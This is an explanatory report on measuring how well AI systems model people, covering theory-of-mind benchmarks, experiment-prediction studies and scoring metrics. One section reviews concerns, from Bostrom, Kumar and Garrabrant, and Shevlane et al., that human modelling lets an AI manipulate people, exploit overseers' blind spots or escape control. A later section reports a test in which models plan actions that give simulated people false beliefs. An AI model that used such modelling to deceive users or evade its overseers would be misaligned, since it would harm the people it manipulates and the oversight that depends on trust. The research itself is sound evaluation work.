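# How well AI systems model people, cultures and institutions, and how this can be measured

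## What it means for an AI system to model people and societies

Human modelling is the capacity of AI systems to represent and predict what people, groups or institutions believe, want and do. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn to continue text from very large collections of human writing and, in doing so, pick up a good deal about the writers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) lists the pretesting of policy messages, digital twins of real people and simulated societies among the emerging applications of human modelling.

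An AI system that models people accurately can give better advice, or warn a government that a policy will backfire. The same accuracy is useful to anyone who wants to manipulate people, and it could help a system mislead those who check its work. Measured accuracy depends heavily on what one counts as a model and how one scores it.

### Three things to model

Suppose a town's reservoir is shrinking and its council is considering a new charge on household water. Anyone who wants to know what will happen has to predict several different things.

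An AI system can model the psychology of individuals, including what a person believes, wants, fears and tends to do. For example, a widower on a fixed pension might read every bill twice and suspect the water company of cheating him. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing such mental states to people. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes two influential accounts of how people do this. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work and test it against experience. According to simulation theory, they ask how they would behave in the other person's place.

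An individual's psychology includes vulnerabilities, which are traits, states or biases that make a particular kind of influence more likely to work against that person's interests. The widower dreads debt, so a leaflet with a false threat of bailiffs would influence him more than it would influence his neighbour. Someone could use the same knowledge about him to write an honest leaflet about paying in instalments, which would probably also help him more than it would help his neighbour.

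Cultural dynamics are the ways in which beliefs, norms and practices spread, change and disappear in a population over time. In the town, the practice might be letting lawns go brown in August. Suppose ten households will each stop watering once a certain number of others have stopped, and these thresholds run from zero to nine, with one household at each. The household with a threshold of zero stops first, the household with a threshold of one follows, and soon all ten lawns are brown. If the second household's threshold were two instead of one, only the first lawn would go brown. Because nearly identical groups can behave so differently, the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who described models of this kind in 1978, warned against inferring a crowd's preferences from its behaviour.

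An institutional decision is one reached by a body with roles and procedures, such as a court, central bank, legislature or company. Suppose five of the town's nine councillors favour the charge, but the council's rules require a two-thirds majority for any new levy. The motion fails, and a system that knew all nine opinions but not the rule would get the result wrong. Roles also matter. The councillor in charge of finance may vote for a charge she dislikes because the law obliges her to balance the budget.

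### Four senses of having a model

People use very different achievements as grounds for saying that a system "has a model" of human behaviour. This section distinguishes four of them, from easiest to hardest.

The least demanding kind of modelling is stating facts about people. A system may correctly report that most people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, that pensioners worry about bills, and that councils avoid raising charges before an election. If the waterworks asks how much water each street will use in July, these facts are of little help because none of them includes a figure for water use.

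Predicting what people will do is harder. Suppose another system predicts July water use to within a few percent from last year's meter readings, garden sizes and the weather forecast. It may also have learned that households paying more per litre use more water, because the districts with higher prices in the region are the ones with big gardens. Relying on this correlation does no harm as long as prices stay the same. But if the system were asked about the new charge, it would forecast that water use will rise.

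To get this right, a system must predict what people would do if something were changed. That means comparing two situations, only one of which will ever occur for a given household. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to different conditions. The treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between an experimental condition and a control condition. A system can predict responses well and treatment effects badly, or the reverse. Suppose 50 percent of residents support the charge without further information, and 52 percent support it if they get a letter explaining it. System A predicts 60 and 62 percent. It is ten points too high both times, but it predicts the letter's two-point effect exactly. System B predicts 51 percent both times, so it is only one point out each time but predicts no effect.

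Li and Ji tested whether real models behave like System B. They used a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, and had three LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predict each participant's answers from a profile. On a 100-point scale, the LLMs missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points of two standard regression models fitted to human data. On treatment effects, the LLMs missed by about 9 points and the regressions by little more than 4. Prompts that included examples from similar respondents gave the smallest individual errors in all three LLMs, but increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of effects on behaviour, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. These models are small and already dated, so the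 numbers may not carry over to current systems. The distinction between errors that cancel and errors that don't will still apply, because it doesn't depend on the particular model.

The hardest achievement is using such predictions to choose actions. A system might correctly forecast that the charge would cut water use by 8 percent and that a letter comparing households with their neighbours would cut it by 3 percent. If the council then asks for a plan that saves 6 percent and the system drafts the letter, it has failed to act on its own forecasts. Researchers use the term functional theory of mind for a system's ability to use the beliefs and desires it attributes to others to choose its own actions well, as opposed to answering questions about them. Tests of theory of mind differ in which of these they measure. Choosing actions also requires things that forecasting does not, such as thinking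 of the options and allowing for how residents will react when they learn that a machine wrote their letter.

A system can succeed at a harder task in this order while failing at an easier one. For example, a system that sends thousands of versions of a payment reminder and keeps whichever brings in the most money will choose effective messages, even if it cannot answer a single question about the recipients. A system that scores poorly on questions about human psychology may therefore still be able to influence people.

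### Groups, individuals and imitation

Predicting a group's overall opinion is also a separate skill from predicting the opinions of its members. Suppose 60 percent of the town opposes the charge. A system that labels a random 60 percent of residents as opponents matches the town's overall opinion exactly, but it is right about an individual resident only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely better than a coin toss. A system that labels everybody an opponent is right about 60 percent of individuals but overestimates the town's opposition by 40 points.

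Which skill matters depends on the use. A campaign that sends one leaflet to every address needs to know about the group. Personalisation, which adapts a message to what is known or inferred about its recipient, requires some knowledge of the individual, or at least of narrow groups the individual belongs to. The errors of about 25 points in Li and Ji's study are for individuals. The regressions did not do much better, which suggests that a short profile of a person holds limited information about how that person will answer.

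Predicting people is also different from imitating them. An LLM asked to write the widower's letter of complaint will produce a convincing one, but it is a single sample of what a man like him might write. The council cannot learn from it whether one resident in ten will complain or one in a thousand. To make a prediction, researchers simulate many people and count what they do, and the count is only as good as the mixture of people that the model produces. Prediction is also possible without imitation, since a regression on meter readings predicts July's water use but cannot write a sentence.

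Simulated people can each seem plausible but still differ from real people as a group. In Li and Ji's human data, people's belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with whether they took action for the environment (0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The simulated people acted more consistently with their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.39 under the basic prompt and 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour.

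This parallels simulation theory. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should start by using its own thinking process to simulate that person. This works tolerably well for people because human minds resemble each other. It is much less certain that an LLM arrives at an answer in a similar way to the widower, and we can only find out by comparing its answers with what he and others like him actually do.

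### Where the concern came from

Concern about this capacity predates the language models that now have some of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers", including social manipulation, that might matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists escaping human control and getting support among the uses of social manipulation. Bostrom's own table groups social and psychological modelling with manipulation and rhetoric. He counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the book's wider assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. His objection has some force for social skill in particular,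 because people with an exceptional understanding of others do not usually end up ruling them.

In the 2019 essay "Thoughts on Human Models", Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advised caution about any advanced AI built on models of people, and they counted imitation of human behaviour as a human model too. If an error in its construction leads a system to do things that its makers would disapprove of, a good psychological model of people lets it work out which mistakes they are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. This is much harder for a system that knows little about people. They therefore claimed that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They also argued that human approval is weaker evidence of good work when the system has learned what humans approve of.

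Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that human models are difficult to avoid. Nobody can plan a transit system without thinking about passengers, and even an abstract puzzle partly reflects the person who set it. They suggested that an AI trained in a virtual environment would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained their leading systems largely on human text, so it is mostly too late to choose whether those systems have human models.

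*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned this concern into a list of nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, several of which depend on modelling people. The entry on persuasion and manipulation covers shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, promoting particular narratives, and convincing people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical acts. It does not separate persuasion from manipulation, although the difference is important for judging harm. Persuasion changes beliefs or actions by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses their judgement by exploiting vulnerabilities or deceiving them. The entry on deception includes accurately predicting the change a lie will produce in a person.

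Shevlane and colleagues list political strategy separately and define it as the ability to perform the "social modelling and planning necessary for an actor to gain and exercise political influence". They add that this ability must extend beyond small-scale settings to situations with many actors and a rich social context. Their example of evidence for it is a high score in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations. This example does not quite match the definition, because gaining influence requires choosing actions well, while a forecasting competition measures whether a system can predict what others will do. A high score would therefore be some evidence of political strategy, but far from proof.

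Later policy work adopted the list. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found it in proposals for when developers should have to stop work on a model, and noted that the 2025 International AI Safety Report associates both theory of mind and persuasion with loss of control over AI. They also relayed the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. With biological weapons, for example, answering exam questions falls well short of helping a novice build one. Similarly, a model can know facts about people without being able to influence them.

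### How to score a prediction

Suppose four different letters to residents would raise support for the water charge by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a system predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation between predicted and true effects is 1, the highest possible, because each prediction is exactly twice the true effect. The average error, however, is 2.5 points, as large as the average effect. Correlation measures whether a system gets the order and relative spacing of the effects right. Calibration is how closely the sizes or probabilities a system predicts match what is observed, and here it is poor. A council could use these predictions to pick the best letter, but they would mislead it about whether that letter is worth the postage.

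Some scores combine both properties. One of them, skill, compares a system's average squared error with that of somebody who predicts zero every time:

skill = 1 − (average squared error of the system ÷ average squared error of predicting zero)

In the example, the system's errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so its average squared error is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) ÷ 4 = 7.5. Predicting zero gives errors of the same size, so its average squared error is also 7.5 and the system's skill is 0. By this measure, a system with a perfect correlation does no better than a prediction that letters never have any effect.

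Real results are similar. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from a collection of US survey experiments. The correlation with the human effects was 0.81 and the skill 0.10. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the skill rose to 0.66. The predictions therefore held much more information than their raw skill indicated, but extracting it required results from real experiments. Effect sizes can be inflated far more than this. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested simulations of real participants in five social science experiments. For simulations built from interviews, surveys or both, the correlation with the participants' own effects was above 0.9, but the simulated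 effects were typically about five times too large. Five experiments are few for estimating a correlation, but the inflation is large enough to be clear.

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score for events that either happen or do not, such as the council passing the charge. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25. If a forecaster gives each of ten motions a 0.8 chance of passing and eight pass, the average score is 0.16. If the forecaster had been certain that all ten would pass, the average would have been 0.20. Forecasters therefore get better scores when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen.

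A score means little until one compares it with a simple baseline, a method that requires little or no understanding. If the council passes 90 percent of its motions, forecasting 0.9 every time, without reading any of them, earns an average Brier score of 0.09. A system that scores 0.10 on this council does slightly worse than that baseline, even though it does much better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 0.5. For experiments, the natural baseline is a prediction of no effect. Shao and colleagues counted how often GPT-4's prediction agreed with the human effect to within a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread in the answers), with enough data to be confident of it. GPT-4 met this standard in 58 of the 156 comparisons, while a prediction of zero met it in 72. Agreement of this kind mostly reflects how many interventions do very little. But GPT-4 also passed in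 16 comparisons where zero failed, and a simulation with the same noise and no response to the intervention would be expected to do so in fewer than two. GPT-4 had therefore learned something about what moves people, which the total number of agreements did not show.

A much newer model showed the same weakness. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate participants in two experiments in which researchers told people how many of their compatriots support action on climate change. The model's effects matched the human ones on three of four targets concerning people's intentions, but a prediction of zero would also have matched all of them. The information shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted the simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. Shao and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight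 than their preregistered tests.

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given how inconsistent the human data are. If sampling noise makes up a fifth of the variance in a set of measured effects, a system that knew every true effect would still correlate with the measurements at only about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8). A score of 0.81 would then be only about 0.08 below the ceiling.

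Researchers often estimate the limit on how accurately a system can predict an individual's answers by asking people the same question twice, but agreement between the two answers is only a rough guide. If someone randomly answers yes 90 percent of the time, their two answers will match 82 percent of the time, but a system that always predicts yes will be right 90 percent of the time. A system's accuracy can therefore exceed people's agreement with their own earlier answers even if it only predicts each person's usual answer.

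Noise in the human data also limits how closely a simulation can be shown to match an experiment. Shao and colleagues calculate that an experiment with two equal groups needs about 540 people in each to show that an independent simulation matches its effect to within a tenth of a standard deviation. Adding simulated people does not reduce that number. In their collection, 63 percent of the comparisons were too imprecise for any independent simulation, however accurate, to pass this test.

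All these scores assume that the system worked out its answer. That assumption may fail if the test items or their answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. For example, if another town has already published the results of its own water charge, a system may repeat those results instead of making a prediction. Contamination also varies in degree. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the two published climate experiments in 20 out of 20 attempts, but when Shao and colleagues formally tested whether it could reproduce the published figure for public support, the recall rate was zero. Recognising a study is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that the model remembered the result. The surest protection is to test on results that were unpublished when the system's training data ended. Famous psychological tests are highly exposed to contamination because they have been discussed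 in print for decades.

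## Tests of reasoning about other minds

Psychologists devised the false-belief test in the 1980s to find out when children come to understand that other people can be wrong. In its best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. A second doll, Anne, then moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who points to the box has reported where the marble is, not where Sally believes it is. The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child who ignored what Sally believes would still answer correctly.

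This is easy to turn into a test for a language model. A researcher writes the scene as a short story, adds the question and compares the model's answer with the correct one. The researcher can also test whether the model can work out what one character thinks another believes, for example by asking where Anne thinks Sally will look. Psychologists call these second-order questions.

The first results were disputed. Michal Kosinski gave LLMs 40 false-belief tasks. The newer models solved many of them, so he suggested that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously. Tomer Ullman objected in 2023 that the models failed after trivial alterations to the stories. If the box and the basket are made of glass, for instance, Sally can see the marble when she returns, but a system that has only learned how the story usually goes will still answer "basket". In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues widened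 the comparison to five kinds of test. Yi, Zhu and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) that leading models now often pass the short classic stories, and that researchers have moved on to longer and more varied ones.

### Where models still fail

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the newer question tests. Its 8,513 items, in Chinese and English, adapt 46 kinds of psychological test into short scenes with multiple-choice questions. Besides beliefs, the items cover emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge, perception and non-literal speech. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025, asking each model every question five times with the four options in different orders. Llama 2 models, among the oldest, got 45 to 55 percent right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max got more than 80 percent.

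The remaining errors are concentrated in questions about what another person perceives, although people find these easy and the human annotators always agreed on the answers. Most models scored between 80 and 95 percent on emotions, desires and non-literal speech, but the median on perception questions was only about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from blind guessing among four options. The models therefore favoured particular wrong answers, perhaps because they described the scene as the narrator sees it.

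GPT-5.1 got 96 percent on a test about emotions that a character hides, which children master late. It got only 62 percent on the See-Know task, which tests judgments of what people know from what they have seen, and which children master early. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older and smaller model, got 5 percent on the earliest of six childhood milestones and 71 percent on the latest. Tong and colleagues infer that LLMs probably arrive at their answers by matching patterns in language rather than by developing as children do. The reversed order is weak evidence for this, because a system could acquire the skills in an unusual order and still have them. LLMs learn from text, while children learn from looking, and novelists explain hidden feelings at length but rarely mention that someone who looked into a box knows what is in it.

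Some details of the test's design also call for caution. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the items and then took the test. When annotators disagreed with GPT-5.1's answer, a researcher revised or discarded the item, which may have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have failed. For a task about how a scene looks from another position, GPT-5.1 could not produce usable new items, so the researchers made them by swapping the nouns in five examples. A model could therefore lose many points because of one awkward example. The prompt also required an option letter straight away, which puts models that benefit from reasoning in writing at a disadvantage.

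Progress on question tests also looks much less steady in another comparison. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks, including part of CogToM. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6 percent, and GPT-5.6-Luna, from 2026, averaged 70.9 percent. The newer model scored 9 points higher on a benchmark of deeply nested beliefs. On SimpleToM, which includes questions about how characters will behave given what they know, it got 49.7 percent, no better than chance with two options, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 65.3 percent. Other researchers had already used all the questions, so contamination may have raised some of the scores. Whatever caused these results, a single average over such benchmarks is a poor guide to which of two models reasons better about people.

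### What a right answer can hide

Stories about beliefs also require skills that have little to do with minds. To know where Sally will look, a reader has to track who was in the room when each object moved, and the longer benchmarks require a lot of this tracking. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from it, Yi and colleagues gave the tracking to an ordinary computer program. An LLM first lists the facts at the start of the story and then the events in order. The program goes through the events, ignores any that are impossible in the current state of the world, and records the state after each of the others. The LLM then receives this record and answers the question.

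On MMToM-QA, a benchmark of 600 questions about people moving around a house, GPT-4o answered 61.4 percent correctly on its own and 88.3 percent when given the record. People score 82.5 percent. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on complex benchmarks of this kind mainly because they parse and track events unreliably, rather than because they reason poorly about beliefs.

This conclusion is partly right, but besides tracking marbles, the program records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. Working that out is a large part of what the Sally test was meant to measure. The gains were also much larger on questions about what a character is trying to do, where GPT-4o improved from 43.5 to 85.7 percent, than on questions about what a character believes, where it improved from 85.3 to 91.0 percent. Its main weakness on this benchmark was therefore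 inferring people's goals from a long series of actions.

A model can also give the right answer while misrepresenting who believes what. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a variant of the Sally story. Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box. But when asked to list everyone's beliefs, it writes that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think Alice still believes it is in the box. This mistake would matter if Bob had to predict what Alice will do, but asking only where Bob will look can't reveal it.

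Bawatneh and colleagues had models extract all the relevant beliefs from 895 stories. The best model reached an F1 score of about 62 percent. F1 combines the share of a model's listed beliefs that are correct with the share of all correct beliefs that it lists. This score probably understates the models' ability somewhat, because the reference lists come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a model that reads a story differently loses points even where its reading is defensible. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing several models with human annotations of 21 stories.

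### Knowing and acting

A system may understand what somebody believes and still fail to act sensibly on it. This is the main complaint of Matthew Riemer and colleagues in their 2024 position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to track or predict what others think and do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act sensibly on those predictions. A player who correctly predicts that an opponent will choose rock, and then loses by choosing scissors, has only the literal kind. Question tests measure only this kind. We hardly notice the difference with a child because we assume that a child who knows where Sally will look for the marble could also use this knowledge to hide it from her, but we have no grounds to assume the same of an LLM.

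The argument has limits. A system can fail to act well for reasons unrelated to other minds, such as misreading the rules or planning badly, so a failed action test is harder to interpret than a wrong answer to a question. Researchers can also test whether answers predict actions, and the result may change from one generation of models to the next.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of functional theory of mind based on Schelling points. A Schelling point is a choice people converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them, such as the main station for two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place. In the paper's game, EAST, two players see the same four words and win only if both choose the same one. Each player has a profession. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one fits both more loosely,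 and one fits neither.

In the hardest version to think through, only one player knows who the other is. Suppose the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know who the other player is. Both are aware of this imbalance.

The surgeon doesn't know that her partner is a tailor, so "fabric" has no special significance for her, and she can't tell that "stitches" connects their professions. She does know that her partner knows she is a surgeon, so she chooses "scalpel", the word most closely associated with surgeons, and relies on her partner to work out her reasoning.

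The tailor first thinks of "fabric", but the surgeon has no reason to choose that. He then thinks of "stitches", which would be the natural choice if each knew the other's profession, but the surgeon doesn't know what the tailor does. The tailor has to set aside what he knows about himself and choose as a surgeon with an unknown partner would, so he chooses "scalpel" and they win.

Models often go wrong at this point. In one game, the model playing the tailor reasoned that the surgeon knew its profession, although its instructions had explicitly ruled this out, and chose "fabric".

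Rocca and colleagues tested each model on ten such sets of words, in three conditions and with three prompts, which made 90 games per model and 1,260 across 14 models. They counted a game as a proper success only if both players chose the word that good reasoning would lead to. Two players choosing at random would both choose that word in one game out of 16.

When both players knew each other's professions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in almost every game, while most of the other models failed in more than half. When only one player knew the other's profession, Gemini 3.1 Pro again succeeded almost every time, while the others typically succeeded in 20 to 30 percent of games. When a game failed, the better-informed player was usually at fault. When neither knew, the right choice was the neutral word, in this case "bicycle". Most models found it in 10 to 30 percent of games if the prompt told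 them to think about what the other player knew. Without this hint, they almost never found it, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

In many of the failed games, the models correctly described what each player knew but still did not choose the same word. These cases support Riemer and colleagues' distinction more directly than the overall scores do.

Two players could always choose the alphabetically first word without any theory of mind. On the ten published sets of words, this baseline would produce the expected word in three out of ten games when only one player knows the other's profession, and in six when neither does, which equals or beats most of the models. Nothing suggests that the models used this rule, but scores of 20 or 30 percent don't demonstrate much reasoning about other minds. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in both of the first two conditions. No fixed rule about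 words could do that, because the expected word changes from one condition to the next while the list stays the same.

There are other reasons to be cautious about that success. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word sets and also judged the models' reasoning. Its judgments did not affect the success rates, which depend only on the chosen words, but its word sets may have, because a model that treated "scalpel" as closer to surgery than "stitches" when writing them will tend to do the same when playing. Every model played only with a copy of itself, so each had to predict a partner that makes the same associations and the same mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only frontier model in the test, and ten of the 14 models came from Google, where the researchers work. Each combination of model, condition and prompt rests on ten games, so a single game shifts a score by ten percentage points. Nobody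 has yet established how well pairs of people do at EAST. This matters most in the condition where neither player knows the other, because many people might also fail to settle on "bicycle".

### Making someone believe something

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally test. Their system has to give Sally a false belief instead of watching her acquire one, and it can do this only by arranging what she sees, not by talking to her.

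The test, NCP-ExploreToM, takes place in a simple simulated building. People notice everything that happens in the room they are in and nothing that happens elsewhere. The system receives a list of goals and can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers, or change a property such as a laptop's charge. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in the reception, with Olivia believing that the laptop is in the break room. The system first moves Olivia and the laptop to the break room, where she sees it. It then sends her to the cafeteria and, once she is gone, moves the laptop to the reception.

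Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, or require one character to have a false belief about another's belief. Slater and colleagues placed each of 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. They gave these to six models, and to 40 people who did 15 tasks each. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same beliefs arise. A model passed a set of questions only if it answered all of them correctly.

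The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. The figures for true beliefs follow from the variances that Slater and colleagues published.

| | Answering questions about false beliefs | Bringing about false beliefs | Bringing about true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 | 88 |
| Human participants | not tested | 55 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 | 77 |
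| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 | 69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | under 1 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 | 86 |

Anyone who judged three of the models by their answers would have greatly overestimated what they could do, which fits Riemer and colleagues' complaint very well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than 80 percent of the question sets correctly but brought about the same kinds of belief less than half the time.

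GPT-5 does not fit this pattern. It did about equally well at answering questions and at acting, but often succeeded on different tasks. It brought about the required false beliefs in 74 cases where it had got at least one question wrong, and failed to do so in 62 cases where it had answered every question correctly. A poor score on the questions would therefore not have shown that GPT-5 couldn't act. Slater and colleagues do not know why it differs, but suggest that training models to act as agents may prepare them better for tasks that call for action. If so, only some models, at some stage of their development, show a gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

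GPT-5 also did much better than the human participants at creating false beliefs, by 80 percent to 55 percent. The human score is a weak baseline, because the participants were online workers paid a flat rate, each task had only one human attempt, and the interface was new to them. In a pilot, people did unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models used, so the researchers built them a visual one with people and objects they could drag. However, the researchers had also excluded anyone who could not pass two practice tasks within five attempts, which would tend to raise the human score. People's pass rate varied less across the five settings, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 5 for GPT-5. The logic of a task is the same whether it is set in a hospital or at a wedding, so GPT-5's reasoning apparently depends in part on the wording.

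Every model did better at creating true beliefs than false ones, but this is little reassurance about safety, though Slater and colleagues call it a positive sign. Claude 3 Haiku did about as well as people at creating true beliefs but almost never managed to create a false one. True beliefs seem to require hardly any planning here, since a character who is in the room when something happens will believe it happened. The difference therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to hide things, not reluctance to deceive. It was smallest in GPT-5, the most capable model, at only 8 points, and was larger in people.

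### Whether better scores help users

If theory-of-mind scores measure something useful, raising them should make a system more helpful to the people who talk to it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with four methods that raise scores on question benchmarks. Two are prompts that tell the model to take the other person's perspective or to think ahead about what may happen. The other two involve additional training. They applied the methods to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, but could not use one of the training methods on GPT-4o.

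In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, coding and editing, none of the methods reliably improved the results. GPT-4o averaged 83.2 percent on one set of problems without any of them and 83.4 percent with the best one. In simulated counselling conversations, the methods did help GPT-4o. The prompt to think ahead raised its overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58, with gains in listening and empathy. Both forms of training in reading minds lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct as a counsellor.

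Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people to talk about a problem of their own choosing, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from different versions of the same model. They showed no significant preference for the improved versions and hardly agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the agreement between their rankings was 0.015 for the versions of GPT-4o and 0.004 for those of Llama.

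This shows that gains on benchmarks can be too small for users to notice, but it does not show that theory of mind is useless to them. The study compared versions of the same model, and both models date from 2024. The difference between a model that gets half of CogToM right and one that gets 80 percent right is far larger than any the participants judged.

### What the tests leave out

None of the benchmarks tests whether a system can infer what a real person is thinking. In EAST, the partner is a copy of the system. In NCP-ExploreToM, the characters go wherever the system sends them and believe whatever they last saw. A real person might ask why they were being moved, forget where an object was, or hear about it from a colleague. Persuasion experiments do involve real people, but a system can succeed in them with good arguments, without modelling the individual listener.

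The two action tests cover only knowledge and beliefs, not emotion. CogToM includes emotion, and models do very well on it, but they choose from four descriptions of a character's feelings after reading a scene written to make those feelings inferable. This doesn't test whether a model can notice over ten messages that someone is hurt and doesn't want to admit it.

These tests also largely leave out culture. Tong and colleagues found little difference between models' results on the Chinese and English versions of CogToM, but the English version is a translation of the Chinese one. The comparison therefore shows that the models can read both languages, but doesn't show that they understand how people in Beijing and Birmingham might interpret the same remark differently.

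Finally, nothing is at stake in the action tests. Neither player loses anything if a game of EAST fails, and Slater and colleagues point out that their tasks give no reason to want a character to hold one belief or another. People with something to lose conceal what they think, and they suspect others of doing the same. A test story about the widower with the water bill would state outright that he thinks the company is cheating him, whereas the council would have to work that out from two curt letters and a late payment.

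## Predicting the results of experiments and surveys

In an experiment or survey, the right answer is what real people did or said, whereas the writer of a false-belief story decides what its characters think. Social scientists have run thousands of experiments and surveys, so researchers can give an AI system the materials from one, ask for a prediction and compare it with the result.

### From simulated respondents to a predicted effect

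The most prominent test of this kind is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to simulate the experiments' participants. A town council could use the same method to test a letter about its water charge.

The council would first write profiles of invented residents. *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz, lists age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook among the details in each profile. The council would then give the model one profile and the letter, and ask it to answer a question as that person, such as how strongly they support the charge on a scale from 1 to 5. It would repeat this for every profile, both with and without the letter. The council would calculate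 the predicted treatment effect from these answers, without asking the model whether letters work. If the answers average 3.4 with the letter and 3.1 without it, the predicted effect is 0.3 points.

Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments. They recorded their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. Shao and colleagues calculate the correlation of 0.81 mentioned earlier for the effects that the original researchers had hypothesised. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people who predicted the same results.

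To check for contamination, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analyzed studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high, so GPT-4 cannot simply have been repeating results from its training data. That data certainly included reports of similar experiments, and the predictions may depend on them. Human experts also rely on similar studies, but we should still expect less from the method when an intervention is unlike anything researchers have tried before.

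The predictions were less accurate for a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, often against the same outcome. Part of the reason may be that a small error is enough to change the order of interventions with similar effects, such as twenty letters that all raise payment rates by between one and two percent. The megastudies also included field experiments, which record what people do in ordinary life instead of what they write in a survey. Pooled forecasts by experts were no better than GPT-4's, so these effects seem to be hard for anyone to predict. In an earlier study, *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts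 of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

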